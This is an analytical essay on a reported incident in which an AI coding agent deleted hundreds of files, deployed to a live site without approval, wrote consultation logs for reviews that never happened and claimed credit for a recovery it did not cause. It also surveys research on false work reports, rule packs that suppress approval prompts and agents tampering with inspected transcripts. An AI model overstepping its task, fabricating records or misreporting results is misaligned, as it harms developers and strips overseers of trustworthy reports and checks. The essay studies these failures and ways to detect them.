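The developer whose files Claude Code deleted was often told to "use Git". *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, by the pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026), agreed that developers should keep a remote copy but didn't consider that a sufficient answer. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA, the test area contained 614 folders that were actually pointers to the working files, and the agent followed them. Many competent people wouldn't have thought of this danger, and claudenews argued that a product needs stronger defaults than "hope the user already built a safety net".

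In practice this would mean that the agent asks for confirmation more clearly before destructive operations and refuses to touch folders outside the expected workspace unless the user has allowed it. The same reasoning applies to the portal. A company that sells an agent for autonomous work can expect customers to be in a hurry and to install packages they haven't read. If the product is safe only when nobody does this, the vendor hasn't designed it for its actual customers.

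Some of Google's users have asked for the same thing. In *Antigravity deleted 1900 lines of code before committed to git*, a user writes that "it should not even be possible". *Critical Bug Report* ends by demanding that Google strictly prevent the agent from changing or deleting existing code without explicit authorization. Requiring authorization for every change to existing code would make the agent tiresome to use, since fixing code usually means changing it, but a limit on large deletions would be much less burdensome.

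*To the Google Gemini Safety & Alignment Team* also asks Google to use the model's system prompts and safety training to make the agent get confirmation before it modifies existing files. A system prompt is the vendor's standing text to the model, so changing it would add one more instruction to a session whose instructions already conflicted. A block in the harness would avoid that problem.

The harness is also where the public account has a gap, because a rule file can't by itself switch off an approval prompt. If the agent deployed to a live site with no real approval, there are several ways it could have happened:

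- The harness didn't require approval for that command by default, which would support the case against the product.
- The developer had turned the requirement off, or approved the prompt without reading it. Either would point to the set-up.
- The package changed the harness's settings as well as adding rules. In that case both the package and a product that let it do so would share the blame.

A recent change to Antigravity may also have contributed. *The Day Code Editors Vanished*, an unsigned and rather heated blog post from Simple AI Guide, describes a mandatory update on 19 May that replaced the product's code editor with a chat interface for directing agents. If the developer was using Antigravity, they may have had the new version for about a day and had fewer chances to notice code disappearing as they worked.

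A harness can also make a model appear to ignore instructions. In the forum thread *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?*, a user posted Claude Opus's analysis of a session in which Gemini 3.5 Flash kept rereading the same files. Claude Opus blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces a session's text with a shorter version when it fills the available space. Details can be lost in the process. Claude Opus also wrote that Flash has a smaller effective working memory than Opus, so the model may share the blame. Claude Opus was guessing about how Google's software works internally, but its general point is sound. If compaction removed an instruction to preserve existing functions, the model would have appeared to disobey the developer even though the harness was partly at fault.

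With stricter defaults, the agent would have had to stop for approval before deleting hundreds of files, and again before changing the live routing, whatever the rule pack contained. The developer might still have clicked "yes" both times. People who dislike interruptions tend to turn strict defaults off, and the market for autonomy packs suggests there are many of them. Strict defaults therefore help most when a developer never meant to give the agent so much freedom, and we don't know whether this developer meant to.

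### How the explanations fit together

The predictions differ most clearly when the reported failures are taken separately.

| One thing changed | Oversized pull request | Outage | False records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | No | Probably not | No |
| No rule pack (36Kr's reading) | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly |
| No rule pack (it-daily's reading) | No | No | No |
| Protected deployment | Yes, but not live | No | Possibly |
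| Stricter defaults | Only if the developer approved it | Only if the developer approved it | Possibly |

More than one explanation can be right, because an accident can have several causes and removing any one of them can be enough to prevent it. The model could have written a bad change, the rules could have led the agent to deploy it without asking, and the developer's permissions and the product's defaults could both have allowed the deployment.

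A combination of these explanations fits the reported facts better than any single one. The model is the most likely cause of the oversized pull request, because no reported rule called for it. The rule pack is the most likely cause of the unapproved deployment and the apparent retry, because its reported rules called for both. The set-up and the product explain why a wrong service name reached the portal's visitors.

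Some of the stronger claims contradict each other. If Gemini would have deleted the code without the pack, it-daily is wrong to clear the model. If any agent with the same access would eventually have done the same, as some critics of the set-up assume, then Gemini isn't unusually reckless. People who blame the set-up and people who blame the product agree that a barrier was missing, but they disagree about whose job it was to put one there, and build logs can't settle that question.

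### The questions that divide them

The explanations conflict most directly over the effect of the rules. Repeating the same request in a copy of the project without the pack would test this. If the agent still produced a 340-file pull request, the pack could at most explain the deployment. If it instead made a tidy 70-line change, the case against the model would be much weaker.

The kind of false record matters because "lied" could describe several different failures. The agent may have filled in paperwork that a rule required, confused a planned recovery with a completed one, or produced a false account that nothing in its instructions prompted. The rule pack would explain the first much better than the last.

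If other models overreach and misreport about as often as Gemini, the developer removed little of the risk by going back to Claude Code. In that case, the set-up and the product deserve more attention.

An ordinary safeguard like a required review on GitHub would probably have stopped the deletions, but it would not have stopped the routing change if the agent published it with "firebase deploy", which bypasses GitHub.

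## Whether the installed rules caused the agent to exceed its task

The developer blamed a rule pack for what the agent did. That explanation contains two claims: that the pack removed the points where a person could have stopped the agent, and that it made the agent attempt far more than its task. The second has much less support, because none of the reported rules is about how much code to change.

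### The reported rules

The pack's rules, as reported, match the events unevenly.

| Reported rule | Event it could explain |
|---|---|
| Assume permission for all actions and never ask for approval | The routing change went live without a question to the developer |
| Deploy every successful build | The same |
| Retry failed deployments without consulting anyone | The commit at minute 19 |
| Edit the rule files when necessary | No reported event |
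| Ask three questions before acting | None, since the agent apparently didn't ask them |

The pack also required consultation logs, which bear on the false records rather than on the size of the change.

An agent could follow both the rule about three questions and the ban on approval prompts, which seem to contradict each other, by asking what the developer wants at the start and then working without interruption. An agent that obeyed the whole pack would have questioned the developer before it touched the code, and a single question about scope might have prevented the 340-file pull request. Neither Bondarev nor it-daily mentions any such questions, so the agent seems to have obeyed only some of the pack, which weakens 36Kr's description of it as "too obedient".

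The developer's warning in memory.md was about the name of the Cloud Run service, the setting that reportedly took the portal down. Nothing in the reported rules conflicts with that warning. The agent could have deployed without asking, as the pack required, and still used the right name.

So something else must explain the wrong name. The agent may never have opened memory.md, or it may have read the warning early in the session and lost track of it. It may also have guessed a plausible name without checking which services existed.

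The instruction to preserve existing functions is similar. A rule to deploy successful builds gives an agent no reason to delete working code first.

### The public package with a matching description

The best public candidate for the reported pack is antigravity-ide, by a developer using the name Dokhacgiakhoa. Its February listing, *antigravity ide*, calls it a "Mindset Installer" that turns an AI agent "from Intern to Lead Engineer". It advertises 573 skills (instruction files for particular kinds of work), 38 specialist agents (personas for the model to adopt) and 25 rules. A setup wizard offers three sizes, the smaller ones with far fewer rules, so two people who installed the same version could have given their agents quite different instructions.

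The package was obscure. Socket listed one maintainer and 143 downloads in a week, down 61%. About three weeks after the project began, it had 329 GitHub stars, according to the SourcePulse directory's entry for *antigravity ide*. The page *dokhacgiakhoa/antigravity-ide* in the skills.sh directory lists 588 installs across 200 agent skills. None of these figures measures how many people were using the pack on live projects in May.

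The package also changed quickly. npm had 79 versions of it by February, and a listing of the later version 4.3.3, also titled *antigravity ide*, has 16 rules instead of 25. Anyone comparing the package with the developer's rules would need the version the developer installed.

The package's name, Vietnamese documentation and installed rule files fit the Reddit account, but other packs share most of these features. Vudovn's *Antigravity Kit* describes a pack that also installs a rules folder and uses GEMINI.md as its main configuration file. Pkg Stats' *ag kit* shows a similar pack with Vietnamese documentation.

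The three questions are at most weak evidence for Vudovn's pack. skills.sh's *brainstorming* reproduces a skill from that pack with a "Socratic Gate", which requires the agent to ask three questions when a user asks it to build something without giving details. For a request to update or change something, the skill has the agent confirm the scope. Pack authors may copy from one another, and antigravity-ide also has a skill called "brainstorming", so this doesn't identify Vudovn's pack either. None of the listings mentions the Turkish trigger phrases, which would be the most distinctive match.

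Nobody has confirmed that antigravity-ide was the package in the incident. Its name makes it a better candidate than the alternatives, but a name and a language are weak evidence for blaming a developer's work. Comparing the rule text in the portal's repository with the package's published versions would probably show whether it was the one used. The project's package.json might not list it, because the documented installation command, "npx antigravity-ide", can run a package without adding it to the project's dependencies.

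### Malicious, compromised or badly written

it-daily calls the package "manipulated" as well as "compromised". Evidence of tampering would be a safe earlier version, a harmful later one and some sign that the maintainer hadn't made the change. it-daily offers none of these.

"Malicious" implies an intention to harm, and the main argument that the package's author had one is the package's resemblance to Google's branding. If the package was antigravity-ide, the author did borrow from Google's product, and calling a set of text files an "IDE" (a code editor with built-in development tools) could confuse users. However, the documentation states near the top that the package is "not an editor".

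Google later made the confusion worse. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* lists "Antigravity IDE" as one of four main Antigravity products. *Recent Update from Antigravity crashes the system. Unable to launch after installation*, on Google's developer forum, dates the separate application of that name to mid-May 2026, when Google split the platform in two. The npm package had used the name since at least February. A developer who came across the package in the week of the incident could easily have mistaken it for Google's new editor, even if its author never intended that.

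The rules may also have been "hidden" only because of their folder's name. Packs of this kind keep their rules in a folder called ".agent", and macOS and Linux normally leave names that begin with a dot out of file listings. The developer could have found rules there that they had never seen, even if nobody had tried to conceal them.

The reported rules contain nothing that would obviously benefit an attacker, such as an instruction to copy passwords or send data elsewhere. They resemble rules someone would write to keep an agent from pausing all the time. An attacker could still have had a motive that isn't clear from the retellings, and a summary of the rules might omit the worst of them.

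The evidence best supports the view that the rules were badly written. The pack reportedly banned approval prompts but also required questions, mixed languages, and kept trigger phrases that looked like leftovers from another template. The public package is similarly careless. Its February documentation lists 38 specialist agents in one place and 42 in another, and its largest size is for "Gemini 1.5 Ultra", a model Google never released. Carelessness alone can make instructions dangerous, particularly when they tell other people's agents to deploy without asking.

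Rule files are a supply-chain risk whatever their author intended, because a project can inherit a problem from something its developers installed. Security tools mostly look for harmful code, but rule files are written in ordinary prose. Version 4.3.3 of antigravity-ide advertises signed builds, which help a user verify where a package came from but not whether its rules are sensible. Someone on the project has to read the rules to judge that, as they would read a contributor's code.

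### How a stranger's rules reach the model

Agents obey rule files from strangers because of how the harness assembles the text for the model. In a product like Antigravity, this happens roughly as follows:

1. The harness begins with the vendor's system prompt.
2. It adds the project's rule files. Agentpedia's *Rules & Configuration*, an unofficial guide, lists three kinds for Antigravity: GEMINI.md, AGENTS.md and the files in .agent/rules. Rules for a narrower part of the project join the general ones instead of replacing them.
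3. It adds the developer's request.
4. As the agent works, the harness adds file contents and command output.

The model normally receives a project note such as memory.md only at the fourth step. But GEMINI.md can import other files, so a single line in it could have given the model the warning at the start. The pack's installer could also have removed such a line if it replaced an existing GEMINI.md with its own. Whether either happened is unknown.

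The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing which parts came from the vendor, the user or a tool. No separate program resolves conflicts between instructions, so even the rule that GEMINI.md takes precedence over AGENTS.md works only if the model follows it.

Developers of language models therefore train them to rank instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one method, which ranks the system prompt first, the user second and text from tools or web pages last. The researchers generated examples to train the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it agreed with a higher-ranked one, and to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction when the two conflicted. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved its resistance to attempts to extract its system prompt by 63%.

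A ranking of this kind doesn't protect a developer from a rule pack. If the agent had found "deploy without asking" on a web page, a well-trained model should have treated it as information. But in GEMINI.md, the same sentence is formatted as one of the user's standing instructions, and the model cannot reliably detect that a stranger wrote it. Training can make a model give rule files less weight than the user's latest message, but developers write rule files because they want the agent to keep following them.

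### Experiments on conflicting instructions

Models often fail to follow the ranking of instructions even when it is clear. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In some examples the instructions agreed, while in others a lower-ranked message contradicted a higher-ranked one. All the models did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly.

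Geng, Li and colleagues used simpler conflicts in *Control Illusion* (2025) so that a program could check the answers, such as one instruction to reply in capitals and another to reply in lower case. Across six models, putting an instruction in the system prompt did not reliably make the model follow it over the conflicting one. The models strongly preferred certain kinds of instruction, whichever message contained them. A coding agent could similarly prefer instructions to go ahead over instructions to hold back, but the experiment used formatting rules and didn't test that.

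The amount of text matters too. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models by asking each to write a business report that included a list of required words. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. A large rule pack could similarly cause an agent to miss some of a developer's instructions. The comparison is loose because an agent usually opens a skill only when it seems relevant, so it wouldn't have all 573 in its context at once.

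Rule packs also tend to use emphatic wording. Vudovn's brainstorming skill opens with "MANDATORY", and its question rule carries a stop sign. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), capitals and similar pressure can make that model follow an instruction too strictly, and when instructions conflict, it tends to follow the one nearer the end of the text. If Gemini 3.5 responded similarly, the emphasis would have favoured the pack, but the developer's request would have had the advantage of coming later, at least early in the session. The guide covers an older model from another company, so it gives little idea of which effect would be stronger in Gemini 3.5.

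The most relevant work, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), tested several coding agents on real programming tasks with and without rule files, some written by the projects' own developers and some by a language model. The agents largely followed the files. For example, they used a particular installation tool an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when no file did. The files also led agents to read more of the project and run more tests, which raised costs by over 20% without much improvement in the success rate.

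Lulla and colleagues found a more favourable effect in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (2026). They ran an agent on 124 pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median running time fell by about 29% and the agent produced about 17% less text. The two results are compatible, because a file can save an agent from searching if it is good but gives it extra work if it is poor.

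These experiments make it plausible that a rule pack changed how the agent worked. Gloaguen and colleagues found that rule files can make an agent read and test more broadly, but neither study of rule files reported anything like the deletion of hundreds of files.

Users of Google's agents often complain of the opposite problem, that the agents ignore rules. In *[BUG/FEEDBACK] Antigravity 2.2.1*, a user reports that models state that they are following the rules and then do something else. The forum thread *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Claude Opus* describes Gemini skipping required planning steps and overriding limits such as "never refactor unrelated code". The thread concerns an earlier model, but its complaint resembles what the portal's developer described, and it attributes the overreach to Gemini ignoring rules.

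### From permission to deletion

If the pack caused the deletions, it must have given the agent a reason to delete code as well as permission to act without asking. It could have done so in a few ways.

The retry rule is the most interesting because it could lead to repeated deletions. Suppose the agent adds a login check and the build fails because an old shop template misuses one of the changed functions. The agent could repair the template, but deleting it would also remove the error. The next build may then fail somewhere else. An agent told to keep going and not allowed to ask for help could delete a great deal of code this way, and each step would look like progress towards a successful build.

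This would connect the deployment rules to the deletions. If it happened, the logs would show a series of failed builds before the pull request, with error messages naming many of the deleted files, but nobody has reported such a series. Also, the reported retry rule covers failed deployments, which differ slightly from failed builds, although an agent might well treat the two alike.

A clean-up instruction elsewhere in the pack may also have led the agent to exceed its task. Vibe Index's *dokhacgiakhoa/antigravity-ide* lists 181 of the public package's skills, including "codebase-cleanup-refactor-clean", "codebase-cleanup-tech-debt" and "production-code-audit". In the similar pack by Vudovn, the agent loads skills automatically according to the task. A request to close gaps in login checks could plausibly have loaded an auditing skill, which could then have led the agent to tidy the project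 generally rather than make a small repair. The skills' instructions can't be known from their names alone, and the developer may have had a different package. Still, a clean-up instruction would fit a pull request made up almost entirely of deletions better than the permission rules do.

The deleted files might have come from a pack, though the developer called the deleted lines working production code, which is a good reason to doubt it. Version 4.3.3 of *antigravity ide* is listed as having about 10,900 files and 669,000 lines, but it is unclear how much of that the installer copies into a project. If someone had committed a pack of that size to the portal's repository, the agent could have deleted 28,745 lines by removing about 4% of it. The names of the 340 files would settle the question.

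A simpler explanation than any of these is that the agent may have overreached even without the rules. The user in *Critical Bug Report* complained of unrequested deletions without mentioning a rule pack. If deletions of this kind happen without packs, finding a pack in the repository afterwards is weak evidence that it caused them. The developer was looking for a cause when he or she found a file full of alarming instructions, which would have looked just as alarming if they were unrelated to the deletions.

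The pack's role in the deletions is therefore unproven, and a clean-up skill or a chain of failed builds is a more plausible cause than the permission rules alone.

### A test that would decide it

An experiment could separate these possibilities. It would use a copy of the repository from before the incident, connected to a dummy hosting project so that the agent could deploy without harming anyone. Each run would use the developer's original request and the same harness and settings. The dummy project would have to return realistic build errors, because otherwise the experiment could not fairly test the retry explanation.

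The runs would fall into four groups: no pack, the full pack, harmless text of the same length, and the pack without its rules on permission, deployment and retries. The harmless text would show whether the amount of text alone makes the agent lose track of the request. Repeating all four groups with at least two other models would show whether the effect is specific to Gemini.

The experimenters should decide in advance what counts as overreach, such as deleting code in more than ten files outside the three in the request. They should also record whether the agent asked any questions, opened memory.md and used the right service name.

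| Where large deletions occur | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only with the full pack | The rules on permission, deployment and retries |
| With the full pack and with those rules removed, but not with harmless text | Another part of the pack, such as a clean-up skill |
| In every group that has added text | The volume of text |
| In all four groups, with Gemini only | The model |
| In all four groups, with every model | The request, the repository or the harness |
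| In none | A rare event, or something missing from the reconstruction |

One run in each group would be almost worthless, since the same agent can behave differently each time. Even if 20 runs produced no large deletion, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. To distinguish a rate of 30% with the pack from 10% without it, the experimenters would need about 60 runs in each group, or 720 in total to test three models in all four groups. They could begin by testing only Gemini with and without the full pack, which would take 120 runs.

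The result would be a probability that the pack caused the original incident. Suppose large deletions occurred in 10% of runs with the pack and 2% without it. If the pack never prevents a deletion, it would cause about four in five of the deletions in runs with it. The developer's explanation would then probably be right, even though 90% of runs with the pack would have no large deletion.

The main obstacle to testing this is that only the developer has the repository and the exact rules. Google may also have changed the model since May. Outsiders could run the experiment on an open-source portal with antigravity-ide or Vudovn's pack, which would show whether packs of this type can cause large deletions. They would still need the developer's files to learn whether the installed rules caused this one.

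## Why the agent wrote false records

The rule pack's role in the deletions is unproven, but it is more directly linked to the invented reviews, because one of its reported rules called for written records of consultation. The agent also credited the portal's recovery to a build that the developer had cancelled, which no reported rule called for. The two kinds of false record may therefore have different causes.

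### The three consultation logs

The agent reportedly added three consultation logs to the portal's repository. These files supposedly recorded reviews of planned changes, with two covering successive "rounds" of consultation and one covering a "consensus". According to it-daily, they suggested that an internal governance process had approved the destructive changes. When the developer asked about the files, the agent reportedly admitted that no consultation had taken place.

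The retellings don't reproduce the exact wording of the rule, so it is unclear whether the agent broke it. The agent would have broken a rule such as "consult two specialists and record their views" by writing the record without holding the review. But it would have obeyed a rule such as "every deployment needs two round files and a consensus file", which requires only that the files exist.

It's also unclear who the agent could have consulted, since a single developer has no review board. Some rule packs supply specialist personas for this purpose. An agent can start a separate subagent for each persona, show it the planned change and collect the replies, which would leave a trace in the session transcript. It can also write all the replies itself in one pass. If the pack's author intended this simpler method, the agent roughly followed the instructions, but the resulting logs would mislead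 a reader just as badly.

The agent reportedly also wrote a post-mortem, an analysis of the outage after it ended, although none of the reported rules called for one.

### What the agent's admission is worth

According to it-daily, the agent admitted that it wrote the files to satisfy automated checks. 36Kr presents the same explanation as its own writer's interpretation, so it-daily may have wrongly attributed a commentator's theory to the agent.

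The admission that no consultation took place is probably true, since there was nobody to consult. But the admission alone is weak evidence, because some models readily agree with whatever a user insists on. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests in which a user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash, probably the model in the portal case, went along with the user in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, while several other models never did this. A developer who asked it "you made these reviews up, didn't you?" might have received a yes even if the reviews were real.

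In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked such admissions against session records. They collected 395 claims that agents had made to real developers and then conceded were wrong or unsupported. They left 56 of these claims unresolved despite the admissions, because the session records did not establish the actual state of the work.

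The agent's account of its motive is weaker still. The model answers "why did you do that?" by continuing the text of the session. It has no record of the computation that produced the earlier files, so unless the session includes some of its written reasoning, it has to infer its motive from the same text an outsider would read. Here the text included a rule requiring consultation logs, so "I did it to satisfy the rule" was the obvious answer whether or not it was true. 36Kr's writer gave the same explanation without access to the model.

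Google's models have generated false information about themselves before. In March 2023, a response from Bard included the claim that its training data contained Gmail, which Google publicly denied. The programmer Simon Willison explained in a blog post that language models have no concept of "self". In *Gemini-2.5-flash vulnerabilities*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes asking Gemini 2.5 Flash why it had stopped working mid-session. The response attributed the problem to automatic fallbacks and a recent change of framework version, which the user says were made up.

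An agent can give an expert-sounding diagnosis of its own failure while it is still inventing things. The user in *This month the simulation and hallucination has gotten so bad* had a Gemini agent that filled a shipwreck-mapping project with invented results. When the user asked how much of its progress report was real, the agent went through it item by item and answered about 5%, mainly a count of the files on disk and some compiled code. The user then gave the clean-up to another Gemini agent, which reported that an audit of the code was running across several machines, although it had never found a way to start one. In its post-mortem, this second agent blamed "happy path" bias, a tendency to assume that each step has worked. That description fits the failure reasonably well, but the agent had no more evidence for it than the user did.

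### Confabulation, the letter of the rule and deception

If the agent's own account settles little, the possible causes have to stand or fall by what else they predict.

Confabulation means producing plausible text without checking whether it is true. Changes to live software often come with a review, so an agent that confabulates might make one up just because a review is expected. If this explanation is right, false statements should appear wherever information is missing, even when they don't benefit the agent. They should become much rarer when the harness gives the model the correct fact.

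An agent can also satisfy the literal wording of a check without serving its purpose. Here, the rule required files, so the agent produced them. ImpossibleBench, for example, tests for this kind of behaviour by giving agents programming tasks whose written instructions conflict with the automated tests, so an agent can pass the tests only by breaking the instructions. If the portal's agent was doing something similar, the logs should match the format the rule prescribed, and the agent should stop producing them if someone removes the rule.

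Deception requires more than a false record. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, defines it as goal-directed behaviour in which an agent misrepresents the actual situation in pursuit of its objectives. If the agent was deceiving in this sense, it would have had access to the correct information, made most of its false statements where the truth would have hindered its objectives, and behaved differently depending on how likely someone was to check.

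Some researchers use the word more loosely. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, study agents that conceal failures from the people they work for. They write g for the task, R for the agent's final report and τ for the full record of what it did, and they use a function Φ that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. "Upward deception" occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

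Since Φ is always 0 or 1, the inequality holds exactly when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. The definition doesn't mention intent, and Guo and colleagues argue that such cases can arise without any objective to deceive. By their standard, a false recovery message counts as deception whatever caused it. The headline of Bondarev's article says Gemini "lied about fixing it", which implies intent. Some of the disagreement over whether the agent lied is therefore about what "lied" means.

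### Why the logs appeared

The best explanation for the logs is that the agent followed the letter of the rule. The pack reportedly required consultation logs, and the agent produced a set that looked complete.

Guo and colleagues provoked similar behaviour in an experiment. In some of their 200 tasks, they asked an agent to download a document and save it under a given name, but gave it no download tool. Across 11 models, agents wrote a fake document and saved it as the real one in an average of 22% of these cases. When the document didn't exist online, the figure was 45%. The researchers scored leniently, counting an agent as honest if either its reply or the file hinted that the contents were synthetic. In both the experiment and the portal case, the instructions called for a file that should have depended on something outside the agent, and the agent supplied the contents itself.

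Agents seem more likely to conceal a failure when the required format leaves no room to report it. In other tasks, the agents had to answer questions from a file that they couldn't open or that lacked the answer. Many of the prompts required a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When the researchers removed that requirement, the share of failures that went unreported fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in the three models they tested.

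Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite change in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as an account balance with a tool that never returned a usable answer. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented a value that the tool's output didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the researchers told the model to begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED", the rate dropped to 0.87%. Telling the model only to verify the tool's output helped much less. If the false logs have the same cause, a pack author could prevent most of them by allowing the entry "no consultation held".

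The rule can't fully explain what the logs contained, though. The agent could have created all three files and written in each that no review had taken place, and a check that looked only for the files would still have passed. Instead, the agent described reviews, so it may have confabulated the contents of the files that the rule required.

A stricter check might have searched the files for a word like "approved". An accurate log would then have blocked the deployment, giving the agent a reason to write a false one. Doing so would come close to deception, even if the agent meant only to get past a program. We would not excuse a building inspector for signing off on an inspection that never happened just because the form required a signature.

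The agent left the logs in plain view in the repository. This is poor evidence against deception, because a false review record can mislead people only if they see it. The agent's quick admission doesn't rule out deception either, because this model appears to agree readily with users. The post-mortem is the best evidence for deception, because no reported rule explains why the agent wrote it. But agents often write summaries nobody asked for, and the retellings don't describe what the post-mortem said.

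### Why the agent claimed the recovery

The rule pack is a much weaker explanation for the recovery message. It reportedly required the agent to retry failed deployments, which explains the recovery build but not why the agent made a false statement about the result.

Confabulation explains the message more easily. The agent may never have been told that the developer had cancelled its build and rolled the portal back. If it then loaded the site, it would have found the portal working and could easily have concluded that its own build had fixed it. A human engineer could make the same mistake if two people were working separately to fix an outage.

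Yang and colleagues found a very similar case among real sessions. An agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it came from an older version of the code that was still running. The new build had not started. The researchers class this as real work or results credited to the wrong version, a category that accounted for 12 of the 339 false claims they could categorize.

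How well confabulation explains the false records depends on what the agent's tools had returned. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was never dishonest under the standard prompt when the tool openly reported an error. When the tool reported success but left the value blank, the rate of dishonesty reached 45.3%. So if the portal's agent had seen only "build started", a false message would be an ordinary failure. If it had seen "build cancelled" and still claimed the recovery, confabulation would be a much less convincing explanation and deception a more serious possibility, though the agent might also have lost track of the status later in a long session.

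### A "simulated success loop" five days earlier

On 15 May 2026, a user of Google's Antigravity filed a bug report about another agent that claimed to have done work it hadn't. *Antigravity bug* (2026) is one user's account and concerns an older model, Gemini 3 Flash, but it includes much more evidence than the portal's developer has published.

The agent displayed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then reported that it had implemented and verified the feature, and included test output with a tick beside each passing test. The user searched the whole computer for the two new files and found neither. The repository's history contained no matching commits, and one of the supposedly modified files had not changed for about two weeks.

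When confronted with this, the agent called the test output "hallucinated" and its own behaviour a "simulated success loop". It said that its changes had been waiting in a temporary buffer for the user's approval, and that it had run the tests before the changes reached the disk. That could explain why the tests ran against missing files, but not why the files were still missing after the user clicked "Accept all". The agent also admitted that it didn't know why its commands had appeared to succeed.

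A fault in the harness could have contributed. According to the agent, the file-writing tool returned "Created file" when it had only proposed creating one. If so, this was the situation that Sethi and colleagues found most dangerous, in which a tool reports success but delivers nothing. Such a fault wouldn't excuse the invented test results. The harness's log of the session would show whether the agent ran the tests, but the published report doesn't include it.

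The user describes two earlier incidents in the same five days. In one, the agent reported that a service was "active" while it was repeatedly crashing and restarting. As with the portal, the agent made a confident claim about a running system, and the user found that it was false by checking the system directly.

### How often coding agents report false success

Coding agents often make false claims about their work. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real coding sessions against records of what the agents had done, and 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Among the admitted claims they categorized, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, for example by calling a task finished when a required part was missing. Only about 4% misreported whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. The invented reviews in the consultation logs belong to this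 small group, so they are a less typical failure than overstating what was achieved.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents falsely claim to have completed a review. They asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and recorded which files each agent opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in Google's own command-line tool, disclosed the gap in only 6 of 40 incomplete runs.

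The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had touched every file missed 32%.

*Low-Cost Assays* gives a more reassuring result. It tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small repositories, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut while reporting the job as done, and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Reading dozens of files is tedious, while claiming to have read them takes no effort, and Smyth and colleagues chose demanding collections because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A login fix in three files resembles the small tasks, but the portal's agent was dealing with an outage by the time it wrote its recovery message.

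The problem is older than these studies. In April 2025 the research organization Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as confirming that agents claim actions they never took. OpenAI traced o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. But OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs.

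By 2026 the vendors themselves were tracking this behaviour in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their cards, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

OpenAI's explanation for o3 is an example of specification gaming, in which a model learns to satisfy the measure of success instead of the goal behind it. If graders reward a convincing summary without checking the work, training favours convincing summaries. Smyth and colleagues suggest goal misgeneralization as an alternative. If the training tasks are easy, a model might finish every task it reports as finished. It could then learn to report success rather than to finish the work, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks.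 Their experiment didn't test either theory. Under both, a model would habitually report success without any plan to fool a particular person, so a high rate of false reports is not in itself evidence of deception.

There is clearer evidence from another 2026 incident that agents produced false records with a specific inspector in mind. OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, according to figures from the evaluator METR that Smyth and colleagues cite. No comparable evidence about the portal is public.

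### Why the review files proved nothing

A record is evidence of an event only if it would probably have been different without the event. If an agent writes a log recording approval whenever its rules require one, the log is certain to appear whether or not a review took place. The log's probability is the same in both cases, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it doesn't change the odds that a review took place.

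A record's value as evidence depends on whether the party under review controls it. Longer logs don't help, because a model can write three detailed files almost as easily as one line. An approval on GitHub is better evidence because GitHub stores it under the reviewer's account and doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. That protection fails if the agent can also log in as the reviewer.

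An agent's own tests have a similar weakness. *FeatureArc* (2026) followed coding agents as they extended a program in stages. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, only 52.7% also passed hidden tests. The figure fell to 24.5% when the previous stage had failed the hidden tests. The agents' tests were real, unlike the consultation logs, but the agents had chosen what to test.

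The developer could easily verify the recovery message without relying on the agent. They could send a live request to the login page, check the status of the cancelled build, or consult the deployment history, which shows which version is serving visitors and when it went live.

Comparing version numbers would have exposed the false "deployed and healthy" report that Yang and colleagues describe, because the healthy result listed the old version number. The developer or an ordinary script should run such checks and read the output directly, because if the agent runs them and passes on the results, the developer is again relying on the agent's report.

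A second model can help catch false claims if it receives the session records as well as the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with those records, and it caught 87% of the false claims in their sample. The same underlying model caught 60% when the researchers gave it the records and asked only whether the report contained anything unfaithful.

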